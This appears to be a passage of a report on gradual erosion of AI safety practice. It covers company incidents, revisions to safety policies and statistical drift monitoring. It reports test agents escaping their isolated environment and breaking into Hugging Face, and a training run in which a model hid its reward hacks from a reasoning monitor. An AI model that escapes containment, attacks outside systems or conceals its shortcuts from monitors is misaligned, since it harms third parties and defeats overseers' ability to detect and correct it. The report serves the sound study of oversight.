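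OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment. It also promised to announce small updates. It had expected this one to be subtle and had not announced it proactively. The new tests address the problem OpenAI found, but giving more weight to testers' judgment probably matters more for problems that nobody has thought to measure.

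### Three changes to Claude Code

In March 2026, users of Claude Code began to complain that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced the complaints to three changes.

| In force | Change | Reason | What checks found beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | The default reasoning effort fell from high to medium | Long periods of thinking made the program seem frozen | Slightly lower intelligence and much less delay on most tasks |
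| 26 March to 10 April | The program deleted old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour | Resuming the session would be faster and cheaper | No problem, although a bug made the program keep deleting reasoning for the rest of the session |
| 16 to 20 April | New instructions limited the length of the model's messages | The new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy | No decline in several weeks of testing |

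Lowering the reasoning effort was reasonable on its own, and Anthropic knew about the drawback and accepted it. Deleting old reasoning was also reasonable as designed, but a bug made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews missed the bug, as did several kinds of test. The length limit passed testing because the tests were too narrow. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop for two models.

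Only two of the changes, the lower effort and the deleted reasoning, were in force at the same time, for 12 days. The complaints were still hard to interpret because the changes affected different users on different schedules, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March. At first, it could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither its own tests nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One of them changed the display in a way that hid the bug in most command-line sessions.

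The way the two companies released their changes affected what they could learn about each one. OpenAI combined its adjustments in one release, so it could undo them all at once, which it did about five days after the release began. But it could say only that each of them "may have played a part". Anthropic released its changes separately and could identify what each one did, but it took 34 days to reverse the reduction in effort, 15 to fix the bug and four to remove the length limit. Separate releases make it easier to find a cause only if someone is measuring the right thing when each change goes out.

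Anthropic later had two of its own models review the faulty code. With access to related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. The bug involved three parts of the system, so a reviewer needed to see more than the edit. Anthropic is now giving its automatic reviewer more of the surrounding code. It also plans to run broad tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, remove lines to see what each one does, and introduce changes gradually if they might make the model less capable.

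These cases are only partial evidence about safety. OpenAI acknowledged that sycophancy can raise concerns about mental health and risky behaviour, whereas Claude Code mainly got worse at programming. Users could also notice both faults more easily than the loss of a safeguard.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's August technical report describes several earlier signs of trouble and how its staff responded.

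Around 26 May, an internal team saw irregular behaviour by an agent, including unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The test continued, and late on 4 July an internal service went down.

The next day, responders found that this service was seriously compromised and took it offline. They fixed the weaknesses they had identified on 5 and 6 July, and cybersecurity testing resumed on 7 July. The events that led to the intrusion began on 8 July, and the attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July.

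OpenAI did not find evidence of its agents' involvement until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. The company has since admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

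Some of this resembles normalization of deviance. A cybersecurity test is meant to show how well an agent can attack computer systems, and OpenAI runs such tests with certain safeguards switched off, so activity that would be alarming elsewhere can look normal. After the responders traced the June alarm to a test, they had an explanation that made it seem less urgent, just as NASA's engineers had an explanation for each damaged O-ring.

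But normalization requires a group to accept a known departure and treat it as a precedent, so a missed warning is not enough. Only six weeks passed between the May observation and the restart in July, and OpenAI's account does not show that anyone used the first incident to excuse the next. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know how the agents were communicating or why it mattered, so they could not have become used to it. Their lack of knowledge is closer to what Vaughan called structural secrecy.

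Staff also don't seem to have knowingly accepted a danger when they responded to the outage. They took the service offline and repaired it, but they seem to have treated the problem as a set of weaknesses to fix rather than a reason to keep the agents switched off, which could have been an ordinary misjudgment. They restarted the service two days after taking it offline, which suggests haste, but OpenAI doesn't explain the timing, so outsiders can't tell whether a deadline influenced the decision.

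Based on the limited public evidence, misjudgment and poor communication explain the events better than normalization does. According to Forlini, OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the account of the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI alone. Normalization would become more likely if records from before May showed that staff had repeatedly traced similar alarms to tests and let the tests continue.

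The test environment may also have had little safety margin from the start, in which case its failure was not drift. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe a disagreement between security practitioners, who mostly blame poor precautions, and AI safety researchers, who mostly blame the agents' goals and behaviour. Kapoor and Narayanan see merit in both views, but agree that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and argue that known methods of control would have prevented the incident.

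### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

A company's safety policy can serve as a reference for decisions about its models only if the policy stays the same. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. That version required stricter safeguards for a model that reached a certain level of dangerous capability, and the company implied that it would pause if it could not provide them. Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times. The table is based on the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the company's other published explanations.

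| Version | What became looser | What became stricter | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | The longest interval between full assessments rose from three months to six, and a required sixfold buffer before danger thresholds disappeared | A new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and new reports on capabilities and safeguards | Frequent deadlines led to less thorough tests, and nobody could predict the right buffer confidently |
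| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic no longer had to define the next level's tests in advance | A new threshold for help with state weapons programs | Capabilities do not come in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The security standard excluded more kinds of insider | No notable change | The main threats did not depend on insiders stealing a model |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The implied promise to pause disappeared, and stronger protection against theft by states became a recommendation for the industry | Public risk reports every three to six months, published safety goals, and outside review in some cases | One company cannot control the total risk if its rivals continue |
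| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Anthropic had to share complete risk reports with at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | An oversight trust could request outside review, and the company had to disclose when it removed information from public reports | Clearer rules, better oversight and protection of sensitive information |

Some of the loosening in version 2.0 followed Anthropic's own failures to meet the first version. Anthropic (2026) lists four such failures in its log of policy updates. It completed one set of tests three days late, and the new version doubled the maximum interval between tests. Tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and the new version dropped that requirement. Anthropic had also replaced some specified tests without updating the policy. An ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update, so Anthropic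 rewrote the passage. Some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the company began to track such gaps.

In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed the rule. It considered the risk minimal in all of them, and more time could well have improved the tests. People have good reason to change a rule that proves impractical, but they may also change one because they have grown used to breaking it. Readers can't tell from the new wording alone which happened here.

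The threshold for automated AI research changed most often. Version 2.0 introduced it, and version 2.1 split it into two levels. The lower one applied to a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, the company judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but said it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower level.

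The remaining threshold concerned AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 changed the details of its definition. A reader comparing version 3.4 only with version 3.3 would mainly see a technical clarification. Comparing it with version 2.1 also shows that the earliest warning level now requires a much more capable AI. In Anthropic's defence, it had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same topics as the analysis the old rule required.

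The most important commitment Anthropic dropped was its implied promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Explaining version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The thresholds had also proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic could have defined future safeguards so that they were easy to achieve, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

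A serious argument for this change is that the world may become less safe if a careful company stops and less careful ones continue. But the same argument gives each company a reason to weaken its promises whenever it expects the others to weaken theirs.

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old promise was less firm than it looked. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being on course to cause a catastrophe. Version 2.0 extended this exception to rivals about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 starts with weaker future safeguards than the old policy, which Anthropic could weaken if rivals did not match it, and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

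Williams and Freund worry that the revision raises the chance of releasing a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. They still came to view it more favourably, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and they would rather it say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would not keep. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could require costly safeguards or a pause.

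### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a major revision in April 2025. Before the revision, the company had said it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). The new version allows OpenAI to release a model with "High" capability if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Good safeguards could make such a model as safe as one that met the old limit. But the decision now depends more on whether the company's leaders, advised by an internal safety group, think the safeguards are good enough.

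OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion from the risks the framework tracks to other policies. A new clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

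Other parts became stricter or more specific. OpenAI introduced reports on how well its safeguards work and made AI self-improvement a separate category. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also requires OpenAI to halt development of a model with "Critical" capability, the highest level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI said that its models had so far been safe partly because they were not very capable, and that this would soon change. It also needed tests that could keep up with more frequent releases. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the greater attention to misaligned models inside the company but found the safeguards too vague to commit OpenAI to much.

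Harmful manipulation, a risk related to persuasion, later reappeared in the risk tiers of a different document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI published the framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company cannot change those requirements by itself, as it can its own policy.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger safeguards, citing the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring required about 20% more computing. Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses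 Frontier RL Training* reported that the company had also paused some training. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model the company had classified as Critical.

### Are AI companies repeating the pattern of past disasters?

Barkett and colleagues argue that they may be. They identify four conditions that preceded *Challenger*, the 737 MAX crashes and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and they find all four in AI companies:

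- *Production pressure.* Companies compete with one another while the United States competes with China, so people who want to slow down have to prove their case.
- *False assurance from past success.* When a model passes its tests and causes no obvious harm, people take this as evidence that both the model and the tests are good.
- *Structural secrecy.* Safety researchers, product teams and leaders have different information, and a warning may not reach the people who can act on it.
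- *Erosion of independent oversight.* Companies write their own safety policies, run the tests and judge the results.

Events in 2025 and 2026 give this argument some support. OpenAI gave favourable user trials more weight than its testers' unease, and its leaders did not know about an important warning sign before the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic openly states that competition limits what it can promise. The evidence for structural secrecy across the industry is weaker, because Barkett and colleagues rely largely on safety researchers who left their companies and criticized them, and those who stayed may have seen things differently.

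The conditions are also common in organizations that never have a disaster. Finding them in an AI company shows that drift is possible, but not that it is happening or how far it has gone.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof". The departures of safety researchers and the revisions of safety policies are consistent with normalization, but also with companies learning under difficult conditions. The team also notes that AI companies are more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage. It argues that awareness is not enough if the pressures stay the same, but admits that this is hard to verify.

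To tell whether companies are learning or normalizing risk, Barkett and colleagues propose looking at the timing and direction of policy revisions. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information and make thresholds stricter or better justified. If they are normalizing risk, revisions should follow competitors' moves, make the language more permissive, and more firmly establish exceptions for competition.

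### What the revisions show so far

Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies have both given competitors a larger role, which fits the prediction for normalization. Anthropic's first version mentioned competitors only in a narrow emergency exception, but in version 3.0 Anthropic gave competition as a main reason for the rewrite. OpenAI added its clause about rivals in 2025. Such clauses can also make a policy stricter. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost. It also promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that the model is safe.

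There is also good evidence that developers learn. OpenAI added sycophancy tests after its failed update and stronger monitoring after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic put its stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025 and found them feasible. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company completed a goal almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways around its protections against biological weapons, and compared the results with those of outside testers it rewarded for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic set this goal and judged its own success, but it had published the goal and deadline in advance, which made them harder to change unnoticed.

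Timing alone will not settle the question, because AI companies release new models so often. Suppose rivals release important models at random times, once every three weeks on average. The chance of at least one release in the 30 days before any given date is

1 − e^(−30/21) ≈ 0.76.

Even if competition had no influence, about three-quarters of policy revisions would therefore come within a month of a rival's release. The chance that all eight of Anthropic's revisions would do so is about one in nine (0.76⁸ ≈ 0.11), so one company's revisions are too few for a convincing test. Researchers could combine the histories of the 12 companies that Williams and Freund count as having such policies, although these companies often respond to the same events.

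A new model can also give a developer both a commercial reason to adjust its safety framework and new safety evidence about what AI can do, as Astra did for OpenAI. Companies' published reasons for revisions are useful, but they may leave out the less flattering ones. Researchers could ask readers who do not know the date or the company to rate each revision as stricter or looser, then compare the ratings with incidents, test results and rivals' releases. The readers should also compare each version with the first one.

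The rewrite of OpenAI's framework could be more informative than most revisions because it followed a serious incident and the company's first Critical model. If the new rules would have stopped the test run after the June alarm, that would be evidence that OpenAI had learned. But if they allow development to continue where the 2025 version required a halt, without new evidence that this is safe, OpenAI will have relaxed the requirement just as one of its models became subject to it.

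## Statistical tests for slow change

A company that has no time to compare each change with every earlier one can still measure the running system at regular intervals and test whether the results are slowly getting worse. It can do this with control charts, which factories have used since the 1920s to monitor processes that are already running, unlike the approval policies against bio-creep, which are used to decide whether to accept a new version.

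Suppose the agent in the invented customer-records service works through 1,000 test requests every week and does something unsafe in 2% of them on average. The weekly share will vary by chance even if the agent stays the same. The *standard deviation* measures the typical size of this variation. For a share *p* of *n* independent tests, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0044,

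or 0.44 percentage points. About two-thirds of the weekly results fall within one standard deviation of the average, and 99.7% fall within three.

### Three kinds of alarm

The simplest control chart, which Walter Shewhart introduced in 1924, raises an alarm when a single result lands more than three standard deviations from a fixed reference. In the example, the upper limit is 3.3%. The chart tests each result separately, so ten slightly bad weeks in a row raise no alarm if each stays within the limit.

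A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up the small deviations. With every result *x(t)* and the reference measured in standard deviations, the running sum is

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − reference − k).

The chart subtracts the allowance *k* at every step, which pulls the sum back toward zero when there is only ordinary noise. The sum can't go below zero, so a run of good results can't offset later bad ones. A second sum tracks movement in the other direction in the same way. Users usually set *k* to half the shift they most want to detect, so *k* = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. The chart raises an alarm when either sum passes a limit, often 5.

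*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, works through 15 simulated measurements with a standard deviation of 5. The average was 50 for the first seven and about 56.5 after that. No single measurement passed the three-standard-deviation limit of 65. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) was 0.14 after the seventh measurement and rose with each of the next five, reaching 5.91 at the twelfth, which triggered an alarm.

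A CUSUM also gives a rough estimate of how far the average has moved and when the shift began. In the textbook's example, it put the new average at 55.2, somewhat below the true value. The sum was last at zero after the first measurement, so anyone searching the log for the cause from that point would have started six measurements too early. If an agent makes many changes between measurements, that could mean reading through dozens of unrelated changes.

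The *exponentially weighted moving average*, or EWMA, is an average in which older results count for less and less:

z(t) = λx(t) + (1 − λ)z(t − 1)

With λ = 0.2, the latest result has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and the one ten steps back about 2%. The chart raises an alarm when this average strays too far from the reference. On the textbook's data it did so at the tenth measurement, two measurements before the CUSUM, but that was luck, because the two methods are almost equally fast on average. Lucas and Saccucci reached the same conclusion after an extensive comparison in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (1990).

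The textbook gives the average number of measurements before each chart raises an alarm:

| Shift in the average, in standard deviations | Three-standard-deviation limit | CUSUM (*k* = 0.5, limit 5) | EWMA (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

If the unsafe share rose from 2% to 2.44%, a shift of one standard deviation, the simple limit would take ten months to detect the change and the CUSUM about ten weeks. The CUSUM would also raise fewer false alarms, one every nine years on average. The simple limit detects large, sudden shifts slightly faster, so many users run both.

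Users can tune the charts to detect slower movement. Lucas and Saccucci set several charts to raise a false alarm once in 500 measurements and compared how long they took to detect a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. The simple limit took 374 measurements, an EWMA with λ = 0.2 took 150, and one with λ = 0.03 took 77. A small λ gives more weight to older measurements, but the chart reacts more slowly to a large shift.

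A company can also make a CUSUM more sensitive for a while after a repair. If it restarts the sum at half the limit instead of zero, the average delay for a shift of one standard deviation falls from 10.4 measurements to 6.4, while the interval between false alarms shrinks only from 465 to 430. This would suit a team that has just rolled back an agent and isn't sure the rollback solved the problem.

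These figures hold only if the company knows the right reference. A team that estimates it from 16 early results will typically be off by a quarter of a standard deviation (1/√16). This error has the same effect on the chart as a small permanent shift. A shift of that size triggers a CUSUM alarm after 139 measurements on average, according to a table from the statistics software maker JMP. The team would get more than three times as many alarms as it expected, and might reasonably decide to reset the reference. If it does so after the system has begun to drift, the new reference will include the drift.

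### A slow rise, measured against two references

The delays in the table are for an average that jumps to a new level and stays there, but erosion is more likely to raise the average gradually. Suppose each change raises it by 0.05 standard deviations, the company measures after every change, and there is no noise. In the example, the unsafe share would rise by about 0.02 percentage points per change, which is too little for any reviewer to notice.

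For the first ten changes, the rise is no larger than the allowance *k* = 0.5, so the CUSUM stays at zero. Then it starts to add up. After change *t*, with *m* = *t* − 10, the sum is

0.05 × (1 + 2 + … + *m*) = 0.025*m*(*m* + 1).

It passes 5 when *m* is 14, at change 24. The EWMA with λ = 0.2 would also raise an alarm at change 24. The average itself passes three standard deviations only after change 60.

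Suppose the company compares each result with the average of the previous ten. Those ten results are, on average, 5.5 changes old, so the apparent rise is always 5.5 × 0.05 = 0.275. That is less than *k*, so the sum stays at zero.

| Change | Average above its original level | CUSUM, fixed reference | Apparent rise over the previous ten results | CUSUM, moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.275 | 0 |
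| 15 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.275 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 2.75 | 0.275 | 0 |
| 24 | 1.20 | 5.25 (alarm) | 0.275 | 0 |
| 60 | 3.00 | Alarm long past | 0.275 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 50.00 | Alarm long past | 0.275 | 0 |

A longer window helps only a little. With the previous 20 results as the reference, the apparent rise is 0.525, so the sum gains 0.025 per change and would take about 200 changes to reach the limit. A drift half as fast would again go undetected. Any moving window will miss a drift that is slow enough, however far it goes.

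Real measurements are noisy, so an unlucky result can cross the simple limit's three-standard-deviation line long before the average does. With normally distributed noise, the simple limit has about an even chance of raising an alarm by change 31. The CUSUM would also tend to raise an alarm earlier than change 24, so it stays ahead, but by fewer than 36 changes.

Noise would also eventually cause a test with a moving reference to raise an alarm. JMP's figure for a shift of 0.25 suggests this would happen after roughly 139 measurements, although noise in the reference makes this only a rough guide. By then the average would have moved about seven standard deviations, but the alarm would show what looked like a small deviation from recent results. Staff who expect occasional false alarms could easily dismiss it.

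The comparison also depends on how often the company measures. If an agent makes 20 changes a day and is tested once a day, the average would move by one standard deviation between tests. The CUSUM and the simple limit would then both signal on the fourth day, after 80 changes, so using the CUSUM would not make up for the infrequent testing.

Moving references are easy to adopt without noticing. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for deploying language models safely, measures drift as the share of requests for which two consecutive versions choose a different kind of outcome, such as answering, refusing, passing the request to a person or authorizing an action. It recommends a permanent set of test requests plus a fresh set from changed conditions. Even on the permanent set, each version is compared only with the one before it. If every update switched another 1% of requests from "ask a person" to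 "authorize", each drift score would be 1%, but after 30 updates 30% of all requests would have been switched.

The measure is still useful for its stated purpose of showing people which requests to inspect after an update. A company that keeps the first version's outcomes on the permanent set could also compare every new version with them, with almost no extra work. *RADE* points out that the measure can't detect a change in what an answer contains if the kind of outcome stays the same, and this added comparison would not fix that.

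### Checking after every result

A CUSUM will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. Ordinary significance tests have the same problem, but worse. A company that tests each week's new results at a 5% error rate has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks (1 − 0.95²⁰).

An *e-value* is a measure of evidence designed for repeated checking. It works like ZayxShawn's betting test for updates, except that the monitor bets on each new result that the system has become worse. The monitor again starts with one unit of money. If nothing has changed, the chance of the total *ever* reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, by a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939, so staff can check the total as often as they like.

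For the customer-records agent, the monitor could bet that the unsafe share has doubled from 2% to 4%. Each unsafe result multiplies the money by 0.04/0.02 = 2, and each safe result multiplies it by 0.96/0.98 ≈ 0.98. If the share is still 2%, the average multiplier is

0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1.

If the share really has doubled, the money typically reaches 20 units after about 380 test requests. If the share has risen only to 3%, this takes almost 3,800 requests, and below about 2.9% the monitor tends to lose money and may never raise an alarm. The size of the bet thus plays the same role as *k* in a CUSUM, and the logarithm of the money is itself a cumulative sum.

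The monitor also loses money while the system is healthy. After 1,000 requests at the original 2%, it would typically have less than 0.002 units left. If the share then doubled, the alarm would take about 1,200 requests instead of 380, because the monitor would first have to win back its losses. The company could top the money up to one unit whenever it fell below that, much as a CUSUM never goes below zero. This would restore the speed of detection but give up the 5% cap on false alarms over the system's lifetime. For an agent expected to run for years before anything goes wrong, fast detection probably matters more than the cap.

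Companies now often use a language model as a *judge* to score each interaction with an AI product, and alert staff when the recent average falls. A lower average can mean that the product has got worse or that the judge has changed, for example because its developer updated it. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses this ambiguity.

In the proposed monitor, a cheap judge scores every item and a stronger, more expensive judge scores a sample. The monitor combines their scores in a running e-value for each category of item, which measures the accumulated evidence that the product has drifted. A second e-value tests whether the judge has changed. People label a set of example items before monitoring begins, and the current judge rescores them at regular intervals. Changes in the product can't affect these examples, so a growing gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the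 judge.

This is a clear use of a fixed reference, and it requires collecting labels only once. But if customers start asking for things the original examples don't cover, the judge could be consistently wrong about the new requests while still matching people's judgments on the old ones. Someone would have to add new examples and keep the old ones, because replacing them would mean the reference was no longer fixed.

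There is some evidence that judges change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that an unannounced update to GPT-4o reversed the result of a replication, and warns that measurements made with commercial models can become invalid within weeks. The replication had a sample of only eight, so chance could explain some of the reversal. Even without this result, the risk is clear, because a company that uses another developer's model as its judge doesn't control when that model changes.

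### Small losses at Meta

Performance engineering provides the best evidence that a company can detect tiny regressions on a large scale. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Meta that monitors about 800,000 series of measurements, such as response times and processor and memory use. The system looks for performance losses caused by changes to code or configurations, the same kinds of change that the agent makes in the customer-records service. It has caught regressions as small as 0.005%.

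Detection at that level is possible because Meta has so many measurements. If a single reading varies by 1%, the average of *n* independent readings varies by 1%/√*n*. For a change of 0.005% to stand out by three standard deviations, the company needs

*n* = (3 × 1 / 0.005)² = 360,000 readings.

A thousand servers that each report once a minute produce 360,000 readings in six hours. These readings are not independent, because a busy evening affects all the servers at once, so in practice averaging alone isn't enough to detect a slow change.

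A safety team has far fewer measurements. It would need about 176,000 test requests to detect a rise in the unsafe share from 2% to 2.1% with the same confidence, and a person or a judge model would have to decide whether each outcome was unsafe. A server records its processor use automatically. FBDetect therefore shows that small regressions are detectable when measurement is easy, objective and constant. The 0.005% is also the smallest loss that the system has caught, not a measure of how many such losses it misses.

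Splitting test results by type of request can reduce the amount of data needed to detect a change. If requests to delete data make up 2% of all test requests, and the share of them that the agent handles unsafely doubles from 2% to 4%, the overall unsafe share rises only from 2% to 2.04%. That rise would be hard to distinguish from random variation, but a chart of deletion requests alone would show the doubling.

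But every extra chart adds false alarms. If Meta applied a plain three-standard-deviation limit to 800,000 series, it would get about 2,160 false alarms each time it checked them. To reduce that to one, it would have to raise the limit to about 4.9 standard deviations, so real losses would have to grow larger before anyone saw them. Even a company that runs only 200 CUSUM charts with daily results, each giving a false alarm every 465 days on average, gets one about every two days.

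Staff who investigate a false alarm every other day will be tempted to raise the chart limits, for the same reason that the failed-login threshold went from 20 an hour to 200. Each small increase can use up some of the monitoring system's own safety margin. The chart limits should therefore be on the list of settings that someone checks against their approved values.

### Indicators that improve for the wrong reason

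A chart can only be as good as the quantity it tracks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run penalized *shortcuts*, or reward hacks, which are ways to score well without properly doing the task. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions.

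According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to such hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who tracked only the terms in the model's reasoning would have concluded that it was becoming more honest.

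If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks rose fourfold, from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell from 89 to 80. This 10% fall is much smaller than the 61% fall in the terms. The two measures count different things, and the model may still have mentioned many shortcuts but in fewer or vaguer words. The count of terms was a poor guide to how often the model mentioned a shortcut, and it fell while the estimated number of hacks rose.

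Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer covered the reasoning. The model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate in that run, so the penalty probably caused the fall. The penalized run was small, but the same thing can happen whenever training pushes a model away from what a monitor counts. The count can fall without a change in the behaviour that people care about.

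A CUSUM set to detect only increases would have stayed at zero throughout, but a two-sided one would have flagged the sudden improvement, and somebody might have asked what caused it. An unexplained improvement in a safety measure deserves the same inquiry as a decline. The fall in NASA's anomaly reports before its disasters may have been a warning of this kind.

A measure can become less informative when one model replaces another, as well as during training. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let a monitor catch an AI system misbehaving are weakening. Monitors commonly read an agent's actions and its written reasoning. If a company replaces the model behind its agent and the number of warnings drops, the new model may be safer, or the monitor may be missing more violations. To find out which, the company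 could plant known violations in both models' logs and check whether the monitor still finds the same share.

### Rare harms and sudden ones

Even an accurate measure is of little use if the harm is very rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 leads to serious damage, and that this risk doubles. The betting monitor, set to look for a doubling, would typically need about 78,000 requests to reach 20 units and raise an alarm. By then, the agent would have caused serious damage about 16 times. In real use, a company would act after the first few incidents without waiting for the alarm. Nobody is hurt in simulated tests, but at 1,000 tests a week the alarm would take about a year and a half.

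A company can get more data by counting something more common that tends to come before the harm, such as blocked attempts to open a forbidden table. Damage to the space shuttle's O-rings was a measure of this kind, since it appeared many times before a joint failed completely in the *Challenger* accident. The substitute must stay connected to the harm, however. If someone widens the agent's permissions, the number of blocked attempts will fall because the system now allows attempts it used to block.

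Control charts are least useful when danger comes from a combination of changes. In the customer-records service, an engineer might have charted the share of records that outsiders could read. It was zero until the fifth change, which gave the partner's addresses access and raised it to 100%. A CUSUM would have raised an alarm on the next measurement, but so would the simplest possible limit, and neither could have warned of the danger earlier. Each of the first four changes had altered what the next one could do without altering the measured share. To find the danger before letting the partner in, the engineer would have needed to review the whole system, which doesn't require a series of measurements.

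## Limits on total change

A full review of the customer-records service would have exposed the danger, but a company can't repeat one for every small edit, so it needs a rule for when to pause for another full review. One option is a *cumulative limit*, a cap on the total risk or change allowed since the last full approval. US nuclear regulators have worked on such rules since the 1990s, and their texts show how hard it is to write one that adds up the total correctly.

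### Adding up the risk of reactor changes

A nuclear operator needs the NRC's approval for many changes to the plant its licence describes. Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), explains how to support a request with numbers. The main one is *core damage frequency*, the number of accidents per year of operation that would be expected to damage the reactor's core. Operators estimate it with a model of how equipment and people can fail, and how often. The NRC's response depends on how much the change would add:

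| Added core damage frequency, per year | NRC's response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers the request, even if nobody has calculated the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

The guide sets corresponding limits, ten times lower, for large early releases of radiation. All these limits are approximate, and following the guide is voluntary.

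Suppose an operator makes nine changes, each of which adds 0.0000009 a year. Every one is below the threshold of 0.000001, but together they add

9 × 0.0000009 = 0.0000081.

A single request for the whole increase would fall in the middle band. If the plant's total had started at 0.000095, the increase would have brought it to 0.0001031, which is over the limit of 1 in 10,000, so the NRC would not have considered the request. Because the nine separate requests each fell in the lowest band, the operator could have made them all without calculating the total.

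The NRC expects operators to track the cumulative effect of their changes. Each new request should list the effects of earlier changes that the plant's risk model does not yet include, so a reviewer should be able to find every earlier change in either the list or the model. But the NRC's guide sets no separate cap on the sum of these changes. The firmest limit is on the plant's total risk, and a plant that started at 0.00005 could make 55 such changes before reaching it.

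Operators can also combine several changes in one request, and the NRC then assesses the changes both individually and together. Operators may not offset a higher risk from a fairly likely event, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with a lower risk from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake. Without that restriction, they could use a calculated improvement to justify a weaker defence against the accidents that are most likely to happen.

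### Changes that need no approval

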